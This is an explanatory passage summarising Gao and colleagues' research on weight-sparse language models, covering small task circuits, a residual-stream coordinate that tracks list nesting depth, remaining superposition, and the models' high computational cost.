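Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The components included neurons and the points at which layers read or write individual stream coordinates. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit's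 components severely damaged performance on the task.

This study examined the residual stream. In the circuit that closes nested lists, three stream coordinates detect an opening bracket. An attention head averages this signal over the preceding text and writes the result to coordinate 1249, whose value represents how deeply the list is nested. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is strong evidence that coordinate 1249 represents nesting depth.

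They also found that the kurtosis of the stream increased as they removed more weights, so its activity was concentrated in fewer coordinates. This is weaker evidence about features, since ordinary models trained with Adam also have outlier coordinates that may not correspond to any feature.

Some sharing remained. In the quotation-mark circuit, some components had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. For more complex tasks, concepts often involved several components that also had other uses, though there was much less of this sharing than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models are still too narrow. The models have thousands of dimensions, while sparse autoencoders can have millions. We cannot tell from the size of one task's circuit how many features the whole stream carries, so these results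 cannot show that every feature has its own dimension.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the units that handle everything else. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

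Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller, but it also made the model less capable, raising its training loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and lowered the loss.
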